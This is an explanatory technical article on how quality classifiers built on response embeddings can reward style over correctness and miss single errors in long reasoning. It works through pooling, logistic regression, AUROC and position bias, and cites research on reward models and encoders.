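# How quality classifiers built on response embeddings misjudge correctness and multi-step reasoning

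## How a classifier over response embeddings scores an answer

A response-embedding classifier is a small statistical model that estimates whether a language model's answer is good. A neural network first turns the answer into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers that represents the text, and the classifier computes a score from that list. Developers use these scores to choose among answers and to decide when a question needs a stronger, more expensive model. The method is fast and takes little compute. Its main weakness is that it can give a high score to a wrong answer that closely resembles good ones.

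Suppose a user asks how much work a Carnot engine (an idealised heat engine) delivers when it takes in 1,000 joules from a reservoir at 127 °C and gives off waste heat to one at 27 °C. A language model replies:

> The efficiency of a Carnot engine depends only on the temperatures of its two reservoirs: η = 1 − T_cold / T_hot. With the given values, η = 1 − 27/127 ≈ 0.787, so the work output is W = ηQ = 0.787 × 1,000 J ≈ 787 J.

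The answer uses a ratio of Celsius temperatures in a formula that requires kelvin, though the formula, the order of the steps and the arithmetic are all correct. Temperatures of roughly 300 and 400 kelvin give an efficiency of 0.25 and 250 joules of work. *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions* (2026) includes the same mistake in a synthetic set of student answers about Carnot engines. A correct answer could differ from this one only in a few numbers, so a classifier trained on earlier physics answers might well accept the wrong one.

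### From text to embedding

A text encoder is a model built to produce embeddings. It splits the reply into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each token in a table. A stack of layers then updates each token's vector using information from the others. After these layers, the vector for "27" reflects the formula around it as well as the number itself.

A recent encoder from Google, which Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2026) describe in *EmbeddingGemma 2*, has 24 such layers and holds 512 numbers per token. If the Carnot reply is 80 tokens long, the last layer's output is a table of 80 × 512 = 40,960 numbers. The encoder has to reduce this table to a single vector whose size does not depend on the length of the text, a step known as pooling. EmbeddingGemma 2 uses mean pooling, which averages the token vectors t₁, …, t_L:

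p = (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_L) / L

A learned linear map f then converts the 512 averaged numbers into 768, and the encoder rescales the result to length one to produce the embedding e = f(p) / ‖f(p)‖. The encoder is trained partly to give matching texts, such as a query and a passage that answers it, more similar embeddings than mismatched ones.

Averaging the token vectors is one of several options. The encoders in *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) add an end-of-text token to the input and keep the last layer's vector at that position, which has 1,024 to 4,096 numbers depending on model size. Each token in these encoders can draw only on earlier tokens, so the end token, which comes last, can draw on the whole text. Max pooling instead keeps the largest value in each dimension across all tokens. According to *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), averaging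 dilutes a signal present in only a few tokens, while max pooling preserves it but is more sensitive to outliers.

Encoders also have a maximum input length, and *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) points out that they discard any text beyond it without warning. With a limit of 512 tokens, an error on the second page of an answer cannot affect the score. Truncation matters much less for the Qwen3 encoders, which accept about 32,000 tokens.

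### From embedding to score

The simplest classifier is logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and squeezes the total into the range between 0 and 1:

s = sigmoid(w·e + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

For example, a classifier with weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −0.5 might score a three-number embedding, e = (0.6, −0.8, 0). The weighted sum w·e is 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2.0, adding b gives 1.5, and the sigmoid of 1.5 is about 0.82. If the training labels were "correct" and "incorrect", this is the estimated probability that the answer is correct. For a 768-number embedding, the classifier consists of 768 weights and b, or 769 numbers in total.

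The weights come from labelled answers. Write y = 1 for a correct answer and y = 0 for an incorrect one. Training looks for the weights that minimise the average of

−[y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)]

over all the examples. This quantity, the cross-entropy loss, is small when the classifier is confidently right and large when it is confidently wrong. A score of 0.82 costs 0.20 if the answer was correct and 1.70 if it was not. The slope of the loss with respect to the weights is (s − y)e for each example, so a step of gradient descent moves w toward the embeddings of correct answers and away from those of incorrect ones, with the largest moves where the score was furthest off. Starting from zero weights and equal numbers of each label, the first step points from the average embedding of the incorrect answers to the average embedding of the correct ones.

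With hundreds of weights and few examples, a classifier can fit chance patterns in its training set. Developers therefore usually add a penalty on large weights, called regularisation. For instance, the logistic regression in *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) adds the sum of the squared weights divided by 2C to the loss, with C = 1.

The same paper tests a small neural network, which computes 128 weighted sums of its input, sets the negative ones to zero, and combines the rest into one score. Logistic regression can only divide the space of embeddings with a flat boundary, accepting everything on one side. The network can bend that boundary, but it has more weights to fit. Both formulas can also take numbers that don't come from embeddings. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026), for example, applies the same sigmoid formula to statistics of a model's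 attention.

A threshold turns the score into a decision. The natural value is 0.5, but a developer who is more worried about accepting wrong answers than rejecting good ones can raise it. The system in *Cluster, Route, Escalate* (2026) sends a question to a stronger model when the estimated probability that the answer is acceptable falls below 0.5. Unlike the classifiers described so far, this system also updates the encoder's weights during training. An embedding classifier in the strict sense leaves the encoder frozen, so it can use only the information the encoder already puts into the vector.

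### Which text, and whose vectors

Researchers apply this arithmetic to several different inputs, and a result for one does not automatically hold for another.

If the encoder receives only the response, the score cannot depend on the question. The reply "250 joules" is correct for the engine above and wrong for most others, but it gets the same embedding and score for all of them.

Adding the prompt helps, though how much depends on the way it enters. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, trains logistic regression on frozen embeddings of the prompt and response to predict whether the answer is correct. If an encoder takes in both as one text, its layers can relate the 27 in the answer to the 27 °C in the question. If a developer encodes them separately and places the two embeddings side by side, logistic regression reduces to

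s = sigmoid(w_p·e_p + w_r·e_r + b)

where e_p is the embedding of the prompt and e_r that of the response. For any one question the prompt term is a constant. It raises or lowers the scores of all candidate answers together and never changes their order.

A classifier can also take a language model's hidden states as input. These are the vectors that the model computes at each layer and token position as it reads or writes text, and a small classifier trained on them is called a probe. *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (Liu, Tang and Tung, 2026) uses hidden states from layer 17 of Qwen3.5-9B, taken from the same pass in which the model wrote the answers. A language model computes the probability of every possible next token from its hidden states, so they can carry information that is missing from the finished text about alternatives the model did not write.

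A probe can also work on a model that reads the answer but didn't write it. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the answers, and models with as few as 0.6 billion parameters processed them together with grading instructions. The probes used the hidden states of these small models, which contain no record of how the Llama model arrived at its answers.

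To tell which of these inputs a paper means by "embedding", a reader needs to know which text the network received, whether it was trained to represent text or to write it, and whether it wrote the answer being scored. The word alone is not enough, since *Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses it for vectors from Gemma 2B, a language model built to generate text. Knowing the architecture is not enough either, because EmbeddingGemma 2 and Qwen3 Embedding both started as language models and became encoders through further training.

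### What the labels measure

A classifier learns to predict its labels, and "good answer" can stand for quite different things.

A reward model gives each answer a score, which is used to select answers or to train another model. Its training labels traditionally come from human preferences. A person compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A common training method, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that the person prefers answer A to answer B at sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where r is each answer's score. Because collecting human judgements is slow, researchers sometimes simulate them. Sun and colleagues used an existing reward model in place of human annotators and varied its error rate from about 5% to about 45%.

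An LLM judge is a language model prompted to read an answer and grade it. Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rate each answer from 1 to 5 on five aspects, including fluency, logicality and factuality, and counted a rating of 4 or more as high quality. A probe trained on these labels predicts DeepSeek-V3's judgments, including its mistakes. LLM judges can also give the same answer different ratings. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judge models rate the same responses ten times each, with some randomness in the output. Even the most consistent judges gave their most frequent rating only 70–80% of the time.

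A checked result comes from testing an answer against the task's own standard. Bouchard compares multiple-choice letters with the answer key, uses algebra software to test whether two mathematical expressions are equal, and runs submitted programs against test cases. Checking and judging can overlap. Liu and colleagues use an LLM judge, but they give it a reference answer and keep only the examples on which it gives the same verdict under three versions of the prompt. People who re-labelled 100 of these examples agreed with the judge on 98.

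The Carnot reply could receive very different labels depending on how it is graded. It is wrong according to an answer key. A judge could reasonably give it 5 for fluency and a low mark for factuality, and a person in a hurry might prefer it to a correct but untidy solution.

### Cost and uses

These classifiers appeal mostly because they save computing time. Sun and colleagues trained a small neural network on 10,000 stored vectors and evaluated it on 4,000 more in 28 seconds on an ordinary processor. The same job took 4,755 seconds on a graphics processor when they fine-tuned Gemma 2B as a reward model. The 28 seconds don't include producing the vectors, but that happens once, and every later experiment can reuse them. They estimate that scoring 500 answers per prompt in a typical study takes more than 100 hours of graphics-processor time with a 2-billion-parameter reward model and about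 a minute with a small model and stored vectors.

An embedding classifier also scores an answer without generating more text. An LLM judge typically has to write out a verdict, and methods that check whether a model's answers are consistent have to sample more of them, ten per question in Liu and colleagues' comparison. Bouchard leaves out both approaches because the extra calls would add to the cost his system is meant to reduce. When the vectors come from the model that wrote the answer, they have already been computed during generation. A separate encoder adds one pass over the text, but it can be small. EmbeddingGemma 2 needs 271 million parameters for text.

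The best-known application is the cascade, in which a cheaper model answers first and a stronger one answers if the score is low. Developers also use such classifiers to filter training data. Li and colleagues, for example, rank answers by score and train a student model on the highest-scoring ones. A reward model built on embeddings can select the best of several answers or provide the reward for further training.

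### Measuring and using the ranking

Accuracy depends on the threshold, so researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) instead. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means the ranking is perfect, and 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance.

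Suppose a classifier gives three correct answers the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two incorrect answers 0.8 and 0.3. There are six ways to pair a correct answer with an incorrect one. The correct answer has the higher score in four of them; the exceptions are 0.7 and 0.4 when paired with 0.8. The AUROC is therefore 4/6, or about 0.67.

A high AUROC over many questions does not guarantee that a classifier can distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question. For example, half the questions in a test set might be easy, with 80% of answers correct, and half hard, with 20% correct. A classifier that scores every answer to an easy question 0.8 and every answer to a hard one 0.3 cannot distinguish between answers to the same question. But a random correct answer comes from an easy question with probability 0.8, and a random incorrect answer comes from a hard one with probability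 0.8. The correct answer therefore scores higher in 64% of pairs and ties in 32%, which gives an AUROC of 0.80 because ties count as half.

This matters for best-of-N selection, in which a system generates N answers to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Only the ranking of answers to the same prompt affects the choice, so the classifier in the last example would do no better than picking at random.

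### Two ways to misjudge an answer

Embedding classifiers may fail in two ways. One is that they learn style instead of correctness. Style means any feature that can change without changing whether the answer is correct, such as length, layout, tone or variable names. A classifier that relies on style will favour answers that look like good ones, including fluent code that fails its tests.

The other failure occurs in long reasoning, where a single wrong step can ruin the result even if hundreds of other sentences are sound. The embedding represents the whole text as one fixed-size vector, and the error may change that vector too little for the classifier to detect. The Carnot reply is short, but it could cause both problems because it is polished and makes one bad substitution among otherwise valid steps.

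## Why a simple classifier can learn style in place of correctness

An embedding classifier can score style instead of correctness even if every label in its training set is accurate. The clearest case is when a developer embeds the prompt and the answer separately, because a linear classifier then cannot check the answer against the question.

### Scores that cannot match an answer to its question

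As described earlier, such a classifier adds a prompt term and an answer term. With x for the prompt, y for the answer and e for the encoder, its score before the sigmoid is

s(x, y) = u·e(x) + v·e(y) + b

where u and v are the weights. Only v·e(y) differs between answers to the same prompt, so a classifier that ranks one answer above another for one prompt does so for every prompt.

With the prompts "2+2" and "2+3" and the candidate answers "4" and "5", ranking "4" first for "2+2" requires v·e("4") > v·e("5"), while ranking "5" first for "2+3" requires the reverse. No weights can satisfy both conditions, regardless of the encoder or the amount of training data. No threshold can have both correct pairs above it and both incorrect pairs below it either, because the two groups have the same total score. Each total includes both prompts and both answers once. The AUROC over these four pairs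 is exactly 0.5 for any weights.

Such a classifier can still learn which questions are easy and which features good answers to different questions share. Some of these features are related to correctness, since an answer that contradicts itself is wrong for almost any prompt, but many are features of layout, length and tone.

The proof applies only when the score is the sum of a prompt part and an answer part, so it no longer holds if the encoder or classifier mixes the two. An encoder that reads the prompt and answer as one text can mix them in its layers. A classifier can mix them with interaction terms, which multiply numbers from one embedding by numbers from the other. For example, if "2+2" and "4" each have the value −1 and "2+3" and "5" each have the value +1, the product is +1 for both correct pairs and −1 for both incorrect ones. A neural network that takes the joined embeddings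 can build such interactions itself, because each of its hidden units combines numbers from both. Computing nonlinear functions of the prompt and answer separately and then adding them does not help.

A model that can read the prompt may still not use it. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined a reward model that reads prompt and response together. When they replaced each prompt with others from the same dataset, the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses stayed centred on its original value. They argue that preference training only has to widen this gap, and a dataset rarely contains the same two responses under different prompts, so the model can reduce its loss by using the responses alone.

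They also built a dataset in which this shortcut fails. They added a request to some prompts for either the longest or the shortest possible response, whichever made the originally rejected response the right choice. As with "4" and "5", the correct ranking of the same two responses now depended on the prompt. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on a mix of the original and modified pairs, and it averaged 46.4% on RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether reward models prefer the better of two answers. Training on the original pairs alone gave 52.0%. The model had mostly learned to prefer certain responses regardless of the prompt.

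Even a score that depends on the prompt may only measure relevance, and "4" and "5" are equally relevant to "2+2". In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder to reconstruct a prompt's embedding from features of a response. They used four responses per prompt so that differences in length and tone would tend to cancel out, and took a small reconstruction error as a sign that the response addresses the prompt. The error was lower for the original response than for a stylistic rewrite in 87.7% of cases, but it was lower for the response people preferred than for the one they rejected in only about 50%. Adding this signal to reward-model training still raised RewardBench accuracy from 83.22% to 86.83%, so it was useful alongside preference labels but could not replace them.

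### How a strong cue outweighs a weak one

A classifier can also favour style when the embedding contains information about correctness. Suppose an embedding has two useful features, one for style and one for correctness. Among correct answers and among incorrect ones, the features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. In the training set, correct answers average 1.0 higher on the style feature, because they tend to be better written, but only 0.2 higher on the correctness feature.

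For a bell curve with variance 1, raising a feature by one unit raises the log-odds that the answer is correct by the difference between the two averages. The contributions of independent features add up, so the best possible score is

1.0 × style + 0.2 × correctness

plus a constant. Logistic regression approaches these weights as the training set grows. Their ratio is 5 to 1, and since multiplying both by 5 leaves the ranking unchanged, the weights can be written as 5 and 1.

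To find the AUROC, draw one correct and one incorrect answer at random and subtract their scores. The average difference is 5 × 1.0 + 1 × 0.2 = 5.2. Each score has variance 5² + 1² = 26, so the difference has variance 52 and a standard deviation of 7.21. The AUROC is the probability that the difference is positive:

Φ(5.2 / 7.21) = Φ(0.72) ≈ 0.76

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

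Now suppose the weights stay at 5 and 1, but style no longer predicts correctness, perhaps because a new model writes equally well whether it is right or wrong. The average difference falls to 5 × 0 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.2. The standard deviation is still 7.21, because style varies as much as before and still has the larger weight. The AUROC drops to Φ(0.2 / 7.21) = Φ(0.03) ≈ 0.51.

A score that used only the correctness feature would do better. Its average difference is also 0.2, but its standard deviation is only √2 ≈ 1.41, which gives Φ(0.14) ≈ 0.56. The same method gives results for test data in which style is reversed, so that incorrect answers are the more polished ones by 1.0:

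| Score | Style tracks correctness | Style is unrelated | Style is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of 5 and 1 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Style only | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Correctness only | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

On data like the training set, the correctness feature adds less than 0.005 to the AUROC that style achieves alone. A developer who tested only on such data would barely notice if the classifier ignored correctness. More training data of the same kind would not help, because the 5 to 1 ratio is already the best one for that data.

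Mao and colleagues deliberately produced a similar effect by training a reward model on pairs in which the preferred response was the longer one 80% of the time. The model soon learned to prefer longer responses regardless of the prompt, and it averaged 50.6% on RewardBench. When they held back pairs that this kind of preference already explained, the average rose to 55.8%.

### Labels that reward style

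In the two-feature example, the labels are accurate and style happens to correlate with them. Preference labels are different because style can be one of the reasons for the label. A well-trained classifier estimates the probability of a label given the embedding. If annotators like bulleted lists, an answer with a list is more likely to be labeled "preferred", and a better classifier will estimate that probability more accurately. A larger network or a more detailed embedding can't fix this, because unlearning the preference would make the classifier worse at predicting the labels.

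Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for stylistic preferences in 2,500 examples from a dataset that developers use to train reward models. When only one of two responses had a list-like structure, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%.

If the first figure reflected structure alone, the Bradley–Terry model would make structure worth log(0.655 / 0.345) ≈ 0.64 points of reward. Suppose annotators choose a correct answer over an incorrect one with the same layout 60% of the time. Correctness would then be worth log(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41 points, and a perfectly fitted reward model would score an incorrect answer with a list above a correct answer without one.

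Some of the structured responses in that dataset may also have been better in other ways. To test this, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite responses so that mainly one feature changed, and asked people to compare the versions. Structure was more strongly associated with people's choices than in the original data, which suggests that they like structure itself. Jargon was less strongly associated with their choices than in the original data, so its small advantage in the training data may come from something that accompanies it.

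LLM judges can have stronger style preferences than people. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared answers with identical content in plain prose and in Markdown, a simple markup for headings, lists and bold type. On 30 pairs, two human annotators chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on average. Four of the five judge models chose it 73–97% of the time, while GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, close to the human rate. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro also tended to prefer an expanded version of the same answer, while Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly towards the shorter one. All five are older models and newer judges may behave differently, but the style a classifier learns to favour depends on who or what labelled its data.

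What a classifier learns also depends on the question its annotators answered. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, a 2026 comparison of human and AI annotations, participants agreed with the two sets about equally often when judging them sentence by sentence. When asked which set they preferred overall, 43.9% chose the AI's and 23.4% the human's, a difference the researchers attribute to style and structure. A classifier trained on the overall preferences would therefore have more reason to favour the AI's style than one trained on the sentence-level judgements.

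Labels from answer keys or test cases remove this problem. They do not prevent the 5-to-1 weighting, which arose with accurate labels.

### What text encoders represent most strongly

How far style outweighs correctness depends partly on the encoder. Researchers usually measure an encoder's sensitivity to one aspect of a text by changing that aspect and calculating the cosine similarity between the old and new embeddings. For embeddings of length one, this is their dot product, which equals 1 when they are identical.

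*Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) compared how changes in style and changes in fact affect embedding similarity. A language model wrote two variants of each of 8,327 test passages. One was a near-copy with a single altered fact, such as "beryllium" in place of "magnesium", and the other was a rewrite in a different style that was meant to keep every fact. A small encoder with 80 million parameters placed the near-copy closer to the original in 99.58% of cases. Average similarity to the original was 0.992 for the near-copies and 0.827 for the rewrites.

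The rewrites were about five times as long as the originals, so the result does not separate the effect of style from that of length. Length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the altered copies also came out ahead on average among the quarter of rewrites whose length increased least. Adeola did not have people check the rewrites for accidental changes of fact.

These similarities also suggest why a classifier might fail to learn factual distinctions. For embeddings of length one, a similarity of c corresponds to a distance of √(2 − 2c), so the typical rewrite moves the embedding by about 0.59 and the altered fact moves it by about 0.13. To change the weighted sum by 2, a classifier needs a weight vector at least 3.4 long for the rewrite and 15.7 long for the altered fact. If regularisation penalises the squared length of the weights, the minimum penalty is about 21 times as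 large for the factual distinction.

Embeddings also represent numbers poorly. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 encoders on 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number, and repeated the test in 17 other number formats. For a question about who owns more than 15% of a company, the answers might mention stakes of 20% and 5%. On average, the encoders placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Encoders built from language models averaged 56%, and older designs averaged 51%. The best result for any encoder and format was 74%, on decimals such as 0.8, while accuracy on four-digit integers was at chance.

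For this task, an encoder must represent both numbers and relate "more than 15%" to 20%, so a low score does not prove that the numbers are missing. To test this more directly, Deng and colleagues embedded 1,000 sentences about a shareholder that differed only in the size of the holding, from 1 to 1,000. The similarity between sentences with neighbouring numbers was close to 1, noticeably higher than when they embedded the numbers alone. Most encoders also did better on the original task when the researchers removed the financial context. The wrong temperatures in the Carnot answer are likewise surrounded by text that a correct answer would share.

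With negation, the competing signal is the topic. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared sentences with their negations and with other sentences. Across the encoders tested, a sentence was closer to its negation than to a sentence on a different topic in about 99% of cases. That is reasonable for a search engine, which should return both "the horse is white" and "the horse is not white" for a query about the horse's colour. But even when the alternative was a close paraphrase, eight recent encoders placed the negation closer about 23% of the time.

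Nam, Langlois and colleagues (2026), in *IDEAlign*, found signs that encoders are sensitive to tone when comparing teachers' comments on students' mathematical reasoning. They rewrote two comments in a more formal style without changing the content. Similarity scores from five encoders rose by 17–82%, while those from two LLM judges changed by 2–5%. With only two comments, the test illustrates the effect but does not reliably estimate it.

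The same researchers asked experts which of three comments expressed the most different idea. The encoders' predictions were about as far from the experts' choices as uniform guesses. The method of converting similarities to predictions probably contributed, because it gives each comment a probability of about one third whenever all three similarities are high, even if the encoder ranks them correctly.

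These experiments test whether an embedding reflects a change in meaning, which is easier than representing whether a statement is true. Even an embedding that clearly separated magnesium from beryllium would not show which metal the experiment used. A classifier needs the source, the question or knowledge of the subject to judge that.

### What a better readout or training set can recover

An embedding may contain a faint signal of correctness even when similarity scores are low. Cosine similarity treats all dimensions alike, while a classifier can give more weight to the ones that matter. A better function from embedding to score could therefore extract the signal.

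Cao's results support this reply for negation. He left the encoders unchanged and gave more weight to dimensions that helped place paraphrases closer than negations. On a harder test that combines negation with antonyms, 200 training examples raised the average accuracy of the eight recent encoders from about 59% to 74% (chance is 33%), so the information was already in the embeddings. However, weights learned from simple negations raised accuracy on the harder test by only about 2 percentage points, so the readout depended heavily on having the right kind of examples.

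Adeola's encoder also captured information that its similarity scores did not show. A logistic regression on the embeddings of two sentences distinguished entailment, where one sentence follows from the other, from contradiction with 87% accuracy. Its inputs included the absolute difference between the embeddings, which is an interaction term of the kind the additive proof does not cover. The inputs also included each embedding separately, so some of that accuracy could come from cues in one sentence alone.

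Another option is to retrain the encoder. Adeola trained it on similar triplets to place the faithful rewrite closer to the original than the altered copy, which raised the share of correct orderings from 0.42% to 29.37%. The similarity gap improved for 98.5% of the test passages, but usually not enough to reverse the order. However, accuracy on entailment and contradiction fell from 87% to 70%. The retrained encoder treated missing information as a sign of difference, and a sentence that follows from another often omits some of that sentence's information.

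Sun and colleagues used small classifiers on frozen Gemma 2B vectors as complete reward models. These classifiers consistently outperformed a fine-tuned GPT-2 reward model. They matched a fine-tuned Gemma 2B on harmlessness data but fell behind it on helpfulness, where the fine-tuned Gemma gained more from additional and more accurate labels. The vectors evidently contain a good deal of usable information about preferences. But because an existing reward model provided both the training labels and the test scores, the experiment can't show how much of that information concerns correctness.

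If correct and incorrect answers in the training set were equally polished, the classifier in the two-feature example would give style no weight, and its AUROC would be 0.56 whether or not style tracked correctness later. That is poor, but a real embedding has hundreds of dimensions and could contain many faint signs of correctness. With 25 independent features as informative as the one in the example, a classifier that ignored style would reach an AUROC of 0.76, the same as style alone achieved. If style still differed by 1.0 between correct and incorrect answers in the training set, the classifier would also use style and reach 0.84, but would fall to 0.69 once style stopped tracking correctness.

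## What pooling does to a long chain of reasoning

The Carnot answer contains one bad substitution in a few lines of text. Models that reason at length can write thousands of tokens of intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer, but the embedding stays the same size.

### Average quality and validity

When each step of a derivation relies on the earlier ones and nothing checks them, the result is valid only if every step is. If true steps score 1 and false steps score 0, a 4-step derivation with one false step averages 0.75 and a 20-step derivation with one false step averages 0.95, but both fail.

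Adding steps makes success less likely even if their average quality stays the same. If each of 20 independent steps has a 0.98 probability of being correct, the probability that all of them are correct is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. With 100 steps, it falls to about 0.13.

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) express this rule as a maximum in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*. They label the text up to each step 1 if it contains an error and 0 if it doesn't, then give the whole trace the largest of these labels. One error changes a maximum from 0 to 1, but it changes an average over 20 steps by only 0.05.

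Logistic regression on a mean-pooled embedding works like the average. Before the encoder rescales the vector, the weighted sum is

w·p = (w·t₁ + w·t₂ + … + w·t_L) / L

so the classifier in effect grades every token vector and averages the grades. A learned linear map after pooling does not alter this, and rescaling only divides the result by a positive number.

### How far an error can move the mean

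Suppose an error changes k of n token vectors, the other vectors stay fixed, and no vector is longer than R. The unchanged vectors cancel when the old mean is subtracted from the new one, which leaves the sum of k differences divided by n. Two vectors of length at most R are at most 2R apart, so

distance between the two means ≤ 2Rk/n

If three token vectors change, the mean moves by at most 0.075R in an 80-token answer and 0.001R in a 6,000-token trace.

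Larger weights don't help a classifier detect a small shift, because they magnify the other differences between traces equally. For example, suppose each step has an error signal that is normally distributed with variance 1 and averages 4 higher for false steps. On single steps, this signal has an AUROC of 0.998. Averaged over n steps, one false step raises the signal by 4/n, while the difference between two traces has a standard deviation of √(2/n). The AUROC is therefore Φ(4/√(2n)), which is 0.92 for 4 steps, 0.74 for 20 and 0.56 for 300.

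The bound does not strictly apply to modern encoders, because their layers mix information between tokens. Replacing "300" with "27" can change all n vectors, and with k = n the bound is 2R, which rules nothing out. An encoder that detected a contradiction could, in principle, record it at every position.

In practice, embeddings of long texts look much like weighted sums of their sentence embeddings. In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) tried to reconstruct document embeddings from the embeddings of their sentences. Across eight encoders and five datasets, the sentences accounted for 87.6% of the variance on average. Choosing the best weights separately for each document helped raise that figure, and the remaining variance could contain the interactions between sentences that a classifier needs.

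### Order and last-token pooling

An average also ignores order. "Convert to kelvin, then divide" and "divide, then convert to kelvin" use the same words, but only the first gives the right Carnot ratio. If each token had a fixed vector, the two instructions would have the same mean. Encoders avoid this by adding information about position and context to the token vectors before pooling, so a classifier can detect a wrong order only if the earlier layers have encoded it in those vectors.

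Last-token pooling skips the final average, so the bound above does not apply to it. However, the last vector still has to represent the entire text, and attention builds it using weighted averages of other vectors at each layer. Dilution can therefore happen inside the network.

*PosIR* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly each token affected the similarity score in Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which uses last-token pooling. The test used 3,131 query-document pairs with the relevant passage near the middle of the document. The effect was largest at the very beginning, dropped sharply, and spiked again at the final position. Across ten encoders, the paper found no clear relationship between pooling method and sensitivity to position.

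### Truncation

An encoder limited to 512 tokens processes about 8.5% of a 6,000-token trace. It discards the rest, which usually includes the final answer, so two traces that begin with the same 512 tokens get the same score even if only one reaches the right result.

The opening of a response gives some evidence of whether the final answer is correct. According to *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), a model whose first reasoning step is wrong usually gives a wrong final answer. But later text tends to be more informative, at least in a model's own hidden states. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.83 for hidden-state features from late steps and 0.63 for those from early steps.

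Newer encoders have largely removed the hard limit on input length. BERT, from 2018, accepts 512 tokens, while ModernBERT accepts about 8,000 and the Qwen3 encoders even more. The whole trace now fits, but the encoder may still represent some parts of it poorly.

### Bias toward the opening

*Dwell in the Beginning* (Coelho, Martins and colleagues, 2024) examined a retrieval model at successive stages of training. After contrastive pre-training, which trains an encoder to place matching texts close together, the model's embeddings already captured the opening of a document best. Fine-tuning made this bias worse.

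Lee and colleagues measured the effect by inserting irrelevant placeholder text equal to 20% of a document. In encoders that use rotary position encoding, a common way to represent word order, the cosine similarity to the original fell to 0.819 when the insertion came first and 0.968 when it came last. The most robust group of encoders scored 0.981 and 0.999. A related analysis of individual sentences showed the same bias after the researchers shuffled them, so it does not depend on writers putting their main points first. The insertion figures may overstate the gap, because the researchers cut overlong texts from the end, which could have removed some of the text inserted there.

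The bias also affects search. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) grouped questions by where the answer appears in a passage and scored each encoder from 0 to 100 on how high it ranked the right passage. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scored 85.2 when the answer began in the first 100 characters and 71.1 when it began after the first 500. These passages averaged only 117 words. Rerankers, which process the question and passage together, stayed within about two points across all positions.

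In *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026) joined three to six Wikipedia articles into documents of up to 8,192 tokens and rotated the order so that each article appeared in every position. With three English articles, the jina-v3 encoder's document embedding had an average similarity of 0.79 to the first article, 0.51 to the second and 0.46 to the third. Jina-v3 uses mean pooling, which gives every token equal weight, so the bias toward the first article must arise in the layers before pooling. In a second encoder, mGTE, the drop was much smaller for English (from 0.75 for the first article to 0.70 and 0.64 for the later ones) but very large for German (from 0.94 to 0.43 for both later articles).

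PosIR separates the effect of position from that of length. Its documents have up to 2,048 tokens and cover ten languages. The table gives the same kind of ranking score as above and a sensitivity index, which is 1 minus the ratio of an encoder's worst score to its best across 20 positions in the document. An index of 0 means position makes no difference.

| Encoder | Pooling | Ranking score, up to 512 tokens | Ranking score, longest documents | Sensitivity, up to 512 tokens | Sensitivity, longest documents |
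|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bge-m3 | First token | 57.2 | 29.7 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Last token | 72.7 | 53.9 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| inf-retriever-v1 | Last token | 74.7 | 54.7 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| llama-embed-nemotron-8b | Mean | 75.8 | 52.3 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | Modified mean | 70.5 | 16.3 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Average of all ten | | 68.8 | 41.2 | 0.18 | 0.41 |

The best recent encoders are much less sensitive to position, but they still lose around 20 points on the longest documents, which are only a third as long as a 6,000-token trace. NV-Embed-v2 was among the most robust encoders on the short passages of *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap*, but its scores collapse on long documents, which Zeng and colleagues link to its training on short, mostly English inputs. It also favours the end of a document over the beginning. Good results on short texts therefore do not guarantee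 good results on long ones.

Much of the bias comes from training data and can be reduced. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, fine-tuned eight models on sets of about 41,000 queries. Within each set, the answers all lay in the same part of the documents, either the beginning, middle or end. Each model became biased towards the position emphasised in its training. Training on a balanced mixture of positions reduced sensitivity to position by 56–87%. Schuhmacher and colleagues reduced the bias in mGTE without retraining by spreading the pooling token's attention evenly over the document.

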